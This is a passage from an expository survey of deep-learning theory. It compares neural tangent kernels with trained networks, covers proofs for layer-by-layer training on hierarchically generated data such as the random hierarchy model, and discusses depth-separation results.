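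A kernel by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues reached 89.8%, the highest figure that Lee and colleagues list. But it has no corresponding finite network, and its designers tuned it on the test set.

Other tests from that period gave mixed results for standard architectures. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2020) describes a wide residual network that followed its linearized version until late in training, and widened versions of VGG-11 and ResNet-18 that did much better than their linearized versions.

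Kernels had a clearer advantage on small data sets. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019), a convolutional NTK beat a 34-layer residual network by 1 to 3 percentage points when both were trained on 10 to 640 CIFAR-10 images. On a standard collection of small tabular data sets, an NTK classifier beat both random forests and the corresponding finite networks. The paper suggests that kernels do well on small data sets because their output varies less, which agrees with the averaging experiment.

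### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In newer comparisons, the difference between the NTK and a trained network still depends on the number of examples, but also on the target. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) defines a feature-learning gap, the NTK's error on new data minus the error of a network trained on the same examples. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the two performed about equally up to roughly 10,000 examples. On synthetic multi-index targets, the NTK fell well behind after about 1,000. The synthetic targets that theorists favour therefore exaggerate the network's advantage on moderate numbers of photographs.

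A kernel can also use the trained network's derivatives. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) did this for a network that predicts a critical temperature from materials data. On one measure, the network's error was 2.11 kelvin, compared with 2.24 for regression with the trained kernel and 21.7 for regression with the kernel from the random starting weights. With the right kernel, a kernel method could therefore predict nearly as well as the network, but getting that kernel required training the network first, so the method doesn't replace training.

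*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the common claim that networks in the kernel regime learn no features. Jacot and colleagues had already noted that each hidden neuron changes less as the width grows, but that the neurons' combined change remains significant and lets the lower layers contribute. The objection is fair as a description of the hidden layers, but the network's predictions still depend on a kernel fixed before training, so any limit on what fixed kernels can learn still applies.

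### Targets that defeat every fixed set of features

Such limits can be proved for all fixed features at once. One example uses the earlier panel of 100 switches, with a lamp that shows the parity of the 11 switches connected to it. Half the time, all 100 switches are set by fair coin flips. The other half, the 11 connected switches are either all on or all off, with equal probability, and the rest are set by fair coin flips.

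The predictor has $N$ features $\psi_i$, each between $-1$ and $1$, chosen before the data is seen. Training can choose any weight vector of length at most $B$.

1. As in the gradient calculation for parities, the squared correlations of one feature with all the parities of fair coins add up to at most 1.
2. There are about $1.4\times10^{14}$ ways to choose 11 switches out of 100. Averaged over these choices, the squared correlations of all $N$ features with the lamp add up to at most $N/(1.4\times10^{14})$, so for some choice they are no larger than that.
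3. For that choice, the correlation between the prediction and the lamp is at most $B\sqrt{N/(1.4\times10^{14})}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
4. The hinge loss on the fair half of the data is at least 1 minus this correlation.

With a million features and $B=1{,}000$, the correlation is at most 0.085, and the loss over all the data is at least 0.457. A predictor that always outputs zero has a loss of 1, so the features can lower the loss on the easy half of the data but hardly at all on the fair half.

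A network can change its features. In the half of the data where the connected switches agree, each of them determines the lamp, so each has a correlation of one half with the lamp over all the data, while the unconnected switches have none. The first gradient step can use this difference to pick out the 11 connected switches, and about a dozen ReLUs of their sum can then compute the parity.

In *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Shi, Wei and Liang (2022) studied a model loosely based on images, where each input is a sum of patterns from an unknown dictionary and the label depends on how many of $k$ relevant patterns are present. They proved that a depth-2 network trained by gradient descent reaches any desired error, but a linear predictor on fixed features cannot do much better than a certain constant loss unless its number of features or the size of its weights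 is exponential in $k$.

They also removed the structure of the inputs, so that every pattern appears independently with probability one half. In this setting, no statistical query algorithm with a polynomial number of queries and polynomial precision can do noticeably better than guessing. The network's advantage over fixed features therefore depends on a data assumption, which the kernel theorems were meant to avoid. Their own theorem also requires an unrealistic width, at least of order $k^{12}/\varepsilon^{3/2}$. For 11 relevant patterns, $k^{12}$ alone is about $3\times10^{12}$.

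### Proofs beyond the kernel regime

In the mean-field regime, features can change even at infinite width. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* describes how the average output of a network with one hidden layer converges to the global optimum in this regime under certain conditions. Most other analyses of feature learning are also limited to depth-2 networks, infinite widths or simplified models.

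*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures Beyond the NTK Regime* (Wang, 2026) covers a much wider range of architectures, including transformers with many layers. The building blocks must be analytic, meaning a power series describes them near every point. This allows softmax attention, layer normalization and smooth activations such as GELU, but excludes ReLU. The inputs must come from a bounded region and have a joint probability density, which rules out exact coincidences. The examples need not be independent, and the labels can be arbitrary.

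Only one layer of the transformer has to be wide. For $N$ examples with $d$-dimensional inputs and outputs, the last hidden block needs more than $Nd$ neurons, or about 154 million for 50,000 examples with 3,072 coordinates. This is far below $10^{28}$, though Wang notes that it may still be more than necessary. The learning rate can also be much larger than in NTK proofs. With a standard initialization and some further conditions on the architecture, its scale depends on the depth and the narrow dimensions of the weight matrices, not on the largest width.

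The proof still uses the tangent kernel, but computes it at the current weights instead of the starting ones. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue $\mu$ determines how much the loss falls at each step. Du and colleagues had to keep this eigenvalue above a fixed level, which forced the weights to stay near their starting values. Wang shows only that it stays positive during gradient descent. This holds for almost every starting point and all but finitely many learning rates in the allowed range, after an arbitrarily small rescaling of the blocks.

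That is a much weaker guarantee, because the eigenvalue may shrink towards zero during training, and progress may slow with it. The theorem guarantees only that gradient descent reaches a region where the gradient is small. Wang also proves that every stationary point outside an exceptional set of measure zero fits the training data perfectly, but gradient descent may approach a point in that set. The analysis covers full-batch gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, and Wang leaves SGD, Adam and Muon for future work.

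It also gives no guarantee about new data. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) gives generalization bounds without assuming infinite width, a fixed kernel or weights that stay near their initial values. These bounds depend on how compressible the network's derivative features are after training, so they can't be evaluated earlier. A learning guarantee would have to show in advance, from the data and the algorithm, that training will produce such features.

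## A layer-by-layer algorithm tested on real images

In 2018 Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved a guarantee of this kind for deep convolutional networks. They assumed that a particular process generates images level by level, and showed that an algorithm that trains one layer at a time recovers the hidden levels. On photographs, a version of the algorithm came within a few percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary training. They sorted earlier work into categories and, by their account, none offered both a proof and usable accuracy.

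### Images built from coarse to fine

The process starts with a label and ends with an image.

1. Draw the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.
2. Draw a small semantic image of $m$ pixels, in which each pixel holds a category such as sky or grass instead of a colour.
3. Replace every pixel by a patch of $s$ pixels, each holding a category from a finer set, such as edges, corners or textures. The old category determines which patches are possible.
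4. Repeat the third step for $k$ rounds in all. The patches of the last round hold grey levels or colours.

Three rounds with 3 by 3 patches turn a 2 by 2 image into one of 54 by 54 pixels. The learning algorithm receives only this final image and its label. Even simple versions of the process produce far too many images to memorize. A toy version for digits, with categories for lines and corners, produces about $1.5\times10^{54}$ images of each digit.

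The proof adds three assumptions about the process:

- Each category produces one of $d$ patches with equal probability, and no patch belongs to two categories.
- At each level, the mean images of the categories are linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others.
- A learner that could see the first semantic image would have an efficient way to predict the label from it.

The first assumption rules out ambiguity, whereas in a photograph the same blue patch may be sky or water. The second uses the mean image of a category $c$, which is

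$$u_c=\mathbb E[\,y\,F_c(z)\,].$$

Here $z$ is the semantic image at that level, and $F_c(z)$ has a 1 at every pixel of category $c$ and a 0 elsewhere. An entry of $u_c$ is positive where the category is more common in images labelled $+1$, and negative where it is more common in images labelled $-1$.

The mean images cannot be strictly linearly independent. Every pixel has exactly one category, so the arrays $F_c(z)$ add up to an array of ones, and the mean images add up to the average of $y$, which is zero. But the proof only requires that no mean image is zero and that no two point in the same direction. The smallest angle between two mean images, $\theta$, and the length of the shortest mean image, $\lambda$, measure how well this weaker condition holds.

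### One block at a time

The algorithm works backwards through the process, from the finest level to the coarsest.

1. Cut the images into patches and cluster those that lie within a distance $\gamma$ of each other.
2. Replace each patch by a vector of length 1 that stands for its cluster, with perpendicular vectors for different clusters. A convolutional layer with the cluster centres as filters does this approximately, if a ReLU with a fixed bias and a pooling step follow it.
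3. Train a two-layer linear network to predict the label. Its first layer applies the same $n$ neurons to every patch, and its second layer combines their responses at all positions.
4. Discard the second layer. The first layer now turns each patch into $n$ numbers, which gives a smaller image.
5. Freeze everything so far and start again with the smaller image. After $k$ rounds, cluster once more and train an ordinary classifier on the result.

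The first step can only group patches that look alike. Two patches of grass may look quite different, and only the labels reveal that they play the same role.

### Why patches with the same role stay together

For the proof, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz train only the first layer of each block, by gradient descent on the population loss, with $-y$ times the output as the loss. Take one neuron, and let $w_j$ be its fixed, random second-layer weight at position $j$. If $x_j$ is the vector for the patch at that position, each gradient step adds

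$$\eta\,\mathbb E\Big[y\sum_j w_j x_j\Big]$$

to the neuron's weights. The response to a particular patch $p$ therefore changes by the inner product of $p$ with this sum. Because the patch vectors are perpendicular, only the positions where $p$ itself occurs contribute. A patch of category $c$ fills a fraction $1/d$ of the places where the category occurs, so the change is

$$\frac{\eta}{d}\,\langle w,u_c\rangle.$$

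This depends on the category but not on the patch. All $d$ patches of a category start close together because the starting weights are tiny. Every step moves them by the same amount, so gradient descent keeps the distances between them fixed while pushing the other categories away.

For example, suppose images labelled $+1$ have sky in the top pixel and grass in the bottom one, and images labelled $-1$ have the reverse. The mean image is $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ for sky and $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for grass. With four patches per category, $w=(1,-0.5)$ and $\eta=0.1$, each step raises the response to each sky patch by about 0.019 and lowers the response to each grass patch by the same amount. After 100 steps the responses are about $1.9$ and $-1.9$. The next round of clustering can then merge the four sky patches, however different they look.

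With this loss the gradient is the same at every step, so $T$ steps of size $\eta$ equal one step of size $\eta T$. The training could be replaced by a table of how much more often each patch occurs at each position in positive images than in negative ones. Patches with matching entries would belong together. The procedure in the proof is therefore close to the moment methods for Gaussian inputs, although it runs as gradient descent.

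### The two theorems

The first theorem covers one block. Let $C$ be the number of categories and $\sigma$ the scale of the starting weights, and train $n$ neurons for $T$ steps with

$$n>\frac{2\pi}{0.23\,\theta}\ln\frac C\delta,\qquad T>\frac{2\sqrt s\,\sigma d}{\eta\lambda}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, patches of the same category end up less than $\sigma$ apart and patches of different categories more than $2\sqrt s\,\sigma$ apart. For $\theta=0.5$ (about 29 degrees), ten categories and $\delta=0.01$, the first condition requires about 380 neurons, and halving the angle doubles that number.

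The factor 0.23 comes from an error in the proof. The proof requires a neuron that pushes two categories in opposite directions, both at a reasonable speed. It multiplies the probability of opposite directions, $\theta/\pi$, by a probability of at least 0.23 for reasonable speeds, as if the two events were independent. But if two mean images are nearly parallel, any neuron that pushes their categories in opposite directions pushes both slowly. For $\theta=0.5$, the probability that a neuron meets both conditions is about 0.003 instead of 0.037, and the proof then requires more than 4,000 neurons.

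This is easy to fix, because two categories separate whenever a neuron pushes them at different speeds, even in the same direction. For any pair, a random neuron has a 62% chance of pushing the two at speeds that differ by more than half a standard deviation. In the example, about ten neurons are therefore enough if training runs for a few times as many steps. A small angle makes training longer but does not require a wider layer.

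The second theorem links the blocks. A patch at the next level consists of $s$ of the smaller pieces that the block has embedded. Two versions of the same patch differ by less than $\sqrt s\,\sigma$, while two different patches differ in at least one piece and so by more than $2\sqrt s\,\sigma$. Clustering with $\gamma=\sqrt s\,\sigma$ therefore groups the patches without error, and the next block receives error-free input. After $k$ rounds the learner has the first semantic image, up to the names of the categories, and the final classifier has an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem does not give the number of examples needed to train the blocks, because the analysis of the blocks uses exact averages over the whole distribution.

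### The test on CIFAR-10

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz built a network of two such blocks for CIFAR-10. In their most accurate version, they sampled about 47,500 patches of 3 by 3 pixels and sorted them into 1,377 clusters in the first block and 3,534 in the second. The trained layers had 155 and 216 neurons. They put either a classifier with three fully connected layers or a linear classifier on top of these blocks.

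They compared the result with a small convolutional network from a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, trained in the ordinary way. They also compared it with the same network when they left the convolutional weights random and trained only the classifier. For a third comparison, they kept the clustering but replaced the trained layer in each block with a random projection.

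| Convolutional layers | Fully connected classifier | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| Block-by-block algorithm | 73.4% | 68.9% |
| Random weights | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Clustering with random projection | 58.6% | 58.8% |

With the larger classifier, ordinary training of the convolutional layers improves on random weights by 11.4 points, and the algorithm improves on them by 8.9. With the linear classifier, the gains are 11.9 and 7.3 points. The algorithm's features apparently need more processing by the final classifier than those from ordinary training.

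All these accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, because the experiment deliberately used no data augmentation, dropout, batch normalization or learning-rate schedule. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon, 2018) lists 96.0% for a wide residual network from 2016, and networks pretrained on much larger image collections have since passed 99%. The paper also lists 82.3% for a linear classifier on scattering features, which come from fixed filters designed by hand. Those omissions make this last comparison uneven, but it leaves open whether the algorithm finds better features than a good designer would.

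### How much the proof explains

The code that produced these accuracies differs from the algorithm in the theorem in almost every component.

| | Theorem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Images from the assumed process, two classes | Photographs, ten classes |
| Patches | Side by side | Overlapping (stride 1), then 2-by-2 max-pooling |
| Clustering | Exact, at a fixed distance | k-means, with a preset number of clusters |
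| Trained weights | First layer of each block | Both layers |
| Loss | $-y$ times the output | Cross-entropy |
| Optimizer | Gradient descent | Adam |
| Examples | The whole distribution | 50,000 images |
| Before the final classifier | One more clustering | No clustering |

Some of these changes are minor, but changing the loss and training both layers alter how the block learns. In the experiment, training each block is a non-convex problem, and the theorem doesn't show that Adam solves it.

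The best evidence for the theory is the comparison with random projections. Replacing the trained layer with a random projection lowers accuracy by 14.8 points with the larger classifier and 10.1 with the linear one, so the step analysed in the first theorem also matters most in practice. But a layer trained on labels could help for many reasons. A more direct test would check whether patches with similar mean images end up close together, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz report no such test. They also did not measure $\theta$ or $\lambda$ on photographs.

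One reason to doubt that $\theta$ is large there is that the theorem relies on categories being distinguishable by where they occur in images of each class. If objects were equally likely to appear anywhere, every mean image would have the same value at all its pixels. Among any three categories, at least two mean images would then point in the same direction, so $\theta$ would be zero. Wheels and windscreens, for instance, would both count only as evidence for a car. Photographs do have typical layouts, with sky above grass and the main object near the centre, but convolutional networks owe much of their success to being insensitive to exact positions.

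Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that the intuition may still hold for photographs, even though their assumptions do not. In their account, clustering merges patches that look alike, and training then brings patches with similar roles close enough for the next clustering to merge them. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm works. Its results are also consistent with this account, but they are much weaker evidence that the algorithm works for the reason given in the proof.

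### Earlier guarantees for generated data

The idea of recovering a hidden process level by level is older, and earlier versions made different compromises.

Arnold and Ollivier (2012), in *Layer-wise training of deep generative models*, assume almost nothing about the data. They train the bottom layer of a generative model as if the layers above could supply whatever input distribution suits it best. If the upper layers then reproduce that distribution exactly, the whole model is globally optimal. Otherwise, the loss in performance is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between that distribution and the one the upper layers produce. However, the guarantee requires perfect training of the bottom layer, which the theorem gives no efficient way to achieve.

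*Provable Bounds for Learning Some Deep Representations* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2013) gave a complete polynomial-time algorithm under a very specific assumption, that a random sparse network generates the data. A few units in the top layer are on, and each layer switches on units in the layer below through random connections, until the bottom layer produces the observed data. The algorithm has to reconstruct the network from this data without labels.

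Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues use an algorithm that looks for pairs of units that are often on together, since such pairs probably share a parent in the layer above. Suppose that one hidden unit in a thousand is on and that each has about ten connections. Two units that share a parent through positive connections are then both on in at least 0.09% of samples, and an unrelated pair in at most 0.01%. A graph algorithm reconstructs the hidden layer from the list of related pairs, and the procedure then repeats one level up. If all connection weights are $\pm1$, the running time grows as the number of layers times the square of the number of units per layer. They could not analyse existing training methods and left tests on real data for later.

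Two years later, *Why Are Deep Nets Reversible* (Arora, Liang and Ma, 2015) moved closer to practical networks. It proved that if a ReLU layer has random Gaussian weights, the same weights can be used in both directions. To generate an input $x$, a sparse hidden vector $h$ passes through the weights and a ReLU, and randomly chosen coordinates of the result are set to zero. The ordinary forward pass on $x$ then recovers $h$ with a relative squared error of about $k/t$, where $h$ has $k$ non-zero entries and $x$ has $t$. The proof covers up to three layers, with stricter conditions for each added layer.

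Arora, Liang and Ma checked their assumption on a real network, which was unusual. In a fully connected layer of AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, the trained weights fit a Gaussian distribution and the singular values were close to those of a random matrix. Adding images generated by the reversed network to the training data gave a small but lasting reduction in test error on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But reversibility also holds for untrained random networks, so it does not explain learning. They listed finding a provably correct learning algorithm for their model as an open problem.

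The 2018 paper is modeled directly on *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models* (Mossel, 2016). In Mossel's paper, the data form a family tree, as in evolution. Each object is a sequence of letters, and each child copies each letter from its parent with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise replaces it at random. A label such as "dog" applies to a whole branch. The learner sees the sequences at the tips of the tree, and only some of them are labeled. Mossel's algorithm groups the most similar sequences, estimates each group's common ancestor, and repeats this one level up.

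Mossel also proved that simpler methods fail, and the 2018 paper does not attempt such a proof. If every parent has four children, the alphabet is large and $\lambda$ lies between 0.25 and 0.5, the level-by-level algorithm labels the remaining sequences correctly, while a method that uses only letter counts from the labelled examples does hardly better than guessing. Mossel warns that these models are not appropriate for images or language, and that the algorithms need data that follow the model exactly. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz put the tree inside each image, so that a patch descends from a pixel, and used a procedure that can run on any images.

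### Layerwise training on larger problems

A method that does well on CIFAR-10 may do poorly on harder data. The accuracy of a linear classifier on scattering features drops from about 82% on CIFAR-10 to 17.4% on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Belilovsky and colleagues showed that layerwise training can work on ImageNet. They train each new layer together with a temporary classifier, then discard the classifier, freeze the layer and go on to the next. They train each layer with ordinary SGD and don't use clustering.

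With linear temporary classifiers, an eight-layer network reached 58.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56.5% for AlexNet. With temporary classifiers that had two hidden layers, VGG-11, an 11-layer network, reached 67.6%, compared with 67.9% when all its layers were trained together. The same approach reached 91.7% on CIFAR-10.

The theory behind these results is much less developed than in the 2018 paper. Adding a layer cannot increase the training error if the optimizer never ends with a higher error than it started with, because the new layer could copy its input. Belilovsky and colleagues also suggest applying guarantees for depth-2 networks to each layer in turn, with the tensor method of Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar as an example. But that method requires knowing the density of the inputs, which is unknown when the inputs are a trained layer's outputs.

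Recent tests show that the accuracy lost by training layers separately depends on the network's shape. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without labels, teaching them to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image. They classified test images by their nearest neighbours among the learned features. In narrow networks, training all layers together was clearly better. In the widest four-layer network, layerwise training did better in all three runs. In the run they show in detail, its accuracy peaked at 78.29%, compared with 77.43% for joint training. Much of the final difference arose because the accuracy of joint training fell after its peak to 75.39%. With eight layers, making the network 16 times wider raised the final accuracy of layerwise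 training by 12.01 points and that of joint training by 0.07, which almost closed the gap.

The gap in loss between block-by-block and joint training is more persistent in language models. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) splits transformers with about 125 and 400 million weights into blocks, each with its own temporary predictor of the next word or word fragment. No gradient passes between blocks. In the smaller model with the simplest predictor, the loss was higher than with joint training by 0.046 for two blocks and 0.132 for four. In the larger model, the best four-block design brought the gap down to 0.062, so the probability given to the correct continuation was about 6% lower on geometric average than with joint training. Training in blocks also reduces the memory each device needs for intermediate results by a factor of up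 to 2.2.

The losses of the individual blocks suggest a reason, since the first block alone predicts almost as well as the whole stack. *LocalProp* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image networks: locally trained blocks separate the classes well early on but then stop improving, while joint training continues to gain. A layer trained to predict the label immediately may not preserve information that later layers could have used. This cannot happen in the 2018 theorem, because the process it assumes gives every level its own signal about the label.

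Freezing trained layers also matters because it keeps the inputs to later layers fixed. In Forward-Forward training, all layers learn at the same time to respond strongly to correct examples and weakly to false ones. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, proved that a single layer converges quickly under conditions similar to those of the kernel theorems. When all layers change at once, their inputs shift, and the bound includes an error that does not vanish. The error also levelled off in an experiment, but whether this is unavoidable remains open. Training one layer at a time removes this problem, but later layers can then no longer correct mistakes in earlier ones.

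Allowing gradients to pass through a few layers recovers much of the accuracy lost in purely local training. *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) reports 73.01% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet for purely local training and 83.98% with larger blocks of layers, 3.6% short of joint training.

These experiments use much larger networks than the 2018 paper did, but they don't come with a proof that the trained network will predict well on new data. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that SGD on residual networks learns very deep hierarchical targets, but leaves practical algorithms and tests on real data for future work.

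## Deep networks on hierarchically structured data

Outside the kernel regime, most proofs about training cover networks of only two or three layers. For deeper networks, *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier theorems about what the networks can express, and about training them when they are linear, infinitely wide or close to a kernel method. Few of these theorems involve each layer building more complex features from simpler ones below it, which is what people usually mean by the benefit of depth. The theorems that do involve this assume that the data or the labels have a matching hierarchy.

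### Why extra layers are hard to analyse

The first hidden layer always receives the data itself, but the inputs to every later layer change while the layers below it learn, as in Forward-Forward training. The gradient that reaches the first hidden layer also passes through upper layers whose weights start out random.

Training layers one at a time and then freezing each one keeps the next layer's inputs fixed. But the bottom layer must still learn something useful before the layers above it can, and its small errors must not grow as they pass through those layers. If each layer doubled the error of the one below, ten layers would multiply it by about a thousand.

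### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, which generates artificial data for studying these problems. The model resembles the process behind the 2018 layerwise algorithm, but it produces strings of symbols instead of images.

The process replaces a label with a string of $s$ symbols, then replaces each of these with $s$ symbols of the next level, and after $L$ levels produces an input of $d=s^L$ symbols. Every symbol has $m$ equally likely replacement strings, called synonyms. The replacement rules are chosen at random once and then stay fixed. No string can come from two different symbols, so the input determines the label.

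Suppose $s=2$, $m=4$ and $L=3$, with four labels and four symbols at every level. Each symbol has four pairs, so the four symbols together account for all 16 possible pairs, and all $4^8=65{,}536$ strings of eight symbols are possible inputs. A learner that knew the synonyms could replace each pair by its parent, shortening the string from eight symbols to four, then to two, then to the label. It would need to know the parent of 16 pairs at each of three levels, 48 facts in all.

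Cagnetta and colleagues used SGD to train all layers of $(L+1)$-layer convolutional networks together. To bring the error below a tenth of that of random guessing, the networks needed about $n_c m^L$ examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. In the example this is 64 per class, or 256 in all. Theorists often leave out the number of classes and compare the scale $m^L=64$ for a deep network with $m^{s^L}=65{,}536$ for a shallow one. In the example, 65,536 is also the number of possible inputs, so a shallow network would learn little about inputs it had not seen. The gap widens quickly with more levels, and at $L=5$ the two numbers are 1,024 and about $1.8\times10^{19}$.

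The figure for shallow networks has weaker support than the one for deep networks. It comes from a heuristic argument and from experiments that trained fully connected depth-2 networks on data with $L=s=2$, where each input has only four symbols. In those experiments, the number of examples needed to reduce the error to 70% of the error from random guessing grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs. Nobody has proved that shallow networks need that many examples on this model.

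Depth alone did not help either. Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks in the kernel regime, where features barely change, and found that these networks also needed a number of examples exponential in $d$, even with an architecture that matched the tree.

### Finding synonyms by counting

The scale $m^L$ can be explained by how often each label occurs with each of the 16 possible values of the first pair of symbols in the input. Two synonyms have the same label frequencies because, once the parent symbol is known, the choice among its replacements carries no further information about the label. Pairs with different parents usually have different frequencies because random rules make some symbols more common under some labels than under others.

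These differences are small, and a learner can detect them only if its sample is large enough. Let $v$ be the number of symbols per level. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the relative size of the differences and of the sampling error from $P$ examples as

$$\Big(\frac{m^L}{mv}\Big)^{-1/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big(\frac{P}{n_c\,m\,v}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

In the example, the differences are about one half and the sampling error is $\sqrt{64/P}$, so the two are equal at $P=256$, which is again $n_cm^L$. The number of symbols cancels out. The estimate assumes large $m$, so it is only a rough guide for $m=4$.

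To check whether trained networks use synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced pairs in the input with synonyms and measured how much each hidden layer's output changed. From the second layer on, the outputs stopped changing under these swaps at about the same training-set size at which the test error fell. The networks also began to treat synonyms at all levels as interchangeable at that size, so the higher levels did not require more data.

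### A proof for layer-by-layer training

Ren, Dandi and colleagues turned this counting argument into a theorem about a deep convolutional network. Their algorithm works from the bottom level up, using fresh examples for each layer.

1. Cut the string into blocks of $s$ symbols. Turn each block into a vector with random Fourier features, which are the cosines and sines of random projections and never change during training.
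2. Train one matrix to predict the label from the first block alone. The method is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.
3. Rescale the output so that its entries add up to 1. It is then close to the list of label probabilities given that block.
4. Apply the trained layer to every block, freeze it, and repeat with the resulting string, which is $s$ times shorter.

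Each step is a convex problem, so gradient descent solves it reliably. Using only the first block loses nothing in the end, because the rules are the same at every position and what a layer learns from that block therefore holds everywhere, and because the top layer has a single block that depends on the whole input.

The network learns to represent each hidden symbol by the list of label probabilities that all the symbol's replacements share. It does not learn the symbols' names, because the labels do not contain them.

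The random features also keep errors from growing. The inner product of two feature vectors is approximately $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $r$ is the distance between the blocks they represent and $\sigma$ is a width the designer chooses. If two versions of the same block are 0.01 apart and different blocks are at least 0.5 apart, then with $\sigma=0.1$ the inner product is about 0.995 for versions of the same block and below 0.000004 for different blocks. Blocks that were roughly distinguishable now have almost perpendicular feature vectors, so the next regression treats them as separate categories. The accuracy a layer must reach depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required of the layer above it.

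The theorem makes these assumptions about the data:

- Every level has the same number of symbols $V$, every symbol has $m$ equally likely replacements, and no string has two possible parents.
- No block is much rarer than the others.
- At level $l$, counted from the top, the label probabilities for blocks with different parents differ by at least about $m^{-l/2}$.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues proved that the last condition, which is the most important, holds with high probability for random rules when $m$, $V$ and $s$ are of order $\log d$, provided that the rules use every symbol equally often in the first position of a block. This condition also explains the sample bound, because detecting a difference of size $m^{-L/2}$ takes about $m^L$ examples. The higher levels need fewer examples, so the bottom level accounts for most of the total. The full bound is $m^L$ times a polynomial in the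 other quantities, and in the regime above this polynomial grows more slowly than any power of $d$.

That polynomial matters for small problems. It contains the factor $V^2m^2sL$, which is 1,536 in the example, so the bound exceeds 98,000 examples even without its logarithms and constants, although there are only 65,536 possible inputs. The theorem therefore confirms how the required number of examples grows, but not the figure of 256 given by the formula from the experiments.

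It also does not show that a network beats other methods on this data. Counting label frequencies and grouping similar ones would also find the synonyms, and Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that this clustering could work with about $\sqrt{n_c}\,m^L$ examples, fewer than their networks needed. It is an open question whether ordinary training of all layers can match that number.

### When layers can be trained one after another

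Ren, Dandi and colleagues suggest that the same strategy works for other hierarchical targets under three informal conditions. First, the label must correlate with the lower-level features, or the bottom layer has nothing to learn from. Second, the signal must be clean, meaning that a lower layer trained on the label does not distort its features to fit parts of the target that higher layers should fit. Third, by fitting its part of the target, a layer must learn features that the next layer can use, though these need not be the true hidden features.

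The random hierarchy model satisfies all three conditions. Its random rules create the correlation. The signal is clean because, given a block's parent, the label is independent of everything below that parent. The label probabilities identify the synonyms, which is all the next layer requires. Ren, Dandi and colleagues present the conditions as sufficient but not necessary.

Their network also requires the branching factor $s$ in advance, since it cuts the input into blocks of that length. If the data were generated in pairs but the blocks had three symbols, each block would contain one whole pair and half of another. It is an open question whether the proof extends to a tree of unknown shape.

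### A proved advantage over shallow networks

Since the shallow half of the comparison is unproved for the random hierarchy model, a different target has provided the first proof. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study sums of products of fair coin flips $x_i=\pm1$. For eight inputs, the terms of one such sum are

$$x_1x_2,\ x_3x_4,\ x_5x_6,\ x_7x_8,\quad x_1x_2x_3x_4,\ x_5x_6x_7x_8,\quad x_1x_2\cdots x_8.$$

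The weights give each level the same total squared size. The last term is the parity of all the inputs, which gradient methods normally cannot learn when the inputs are fair coin flips. Here the shorter products in the target give these methods intermediate steps towards it. Each pair is a product of two inputs, and each longer product is the product of two shorter ones.

The learner follows this path with one layer per level. Each layer forms all products of up to two features found so far, including the original inputs, and adjusts their weights one at a time by gradient descent on the squared error. It then sets small weights to zero, which removes products that do not occur in the target. It also avoids duplicates, because once one copy of a product has fitted its share of the label, nothing remains for a second copy to fit. Each layer has to check only about $2d^2$ products, whereas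 checking all $2^d$ would be infeasible.

The part of the proof about shallow networks shows that a constant-depth network is close to a low-degree polynomial. At least a third of the target's squared size lies in products of $\sqrt d$ or more inputs, which such a polynomial cannot represent. The shallow network's root-mean-square error is therefore at least one quarter, regardless of the algorithm used to set its weights.

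Both halves of the result have demanding conditions. The shallow networks must have smooth activations such as tanh or GELU, which excludes ReLU, and each weight matrix may stretch a vector by at most a factor of $d^{c_0}$ for a very small $c_0$. With two hidden layers, $c_0$ must be below $1/4096$, so the theorem allows a stretching factor of 2 only if there are more than $2^{4096}$ inputs. The deep learner's stated number of examples per layer grows as $d^{10}$, ignoring logarithms. The learner is a specially built network of products, trained by an unusual procedure. Ren, Wang and Lee name standard architectures and joint training of all layers as the next goals.

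### Learning when every intermediate label is available

In the theorems so far, the learner receives only the final label. Amit Daniely's *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* assumes much more about the labels but nothing about the input distribution.

Every example comes with the correct answers to $n$ yes-or-no questions. Some answers are simple functions of the input, and the rest are simple functions of simpler answers. "Simple function" means a polynomial threshold function, which computes a polynomial of degree at most $K$ and answers yes if the result is positive. For photographs, the levels might be "dark region", then "wheel", then "car". The learner does not know which questions belong to which level.

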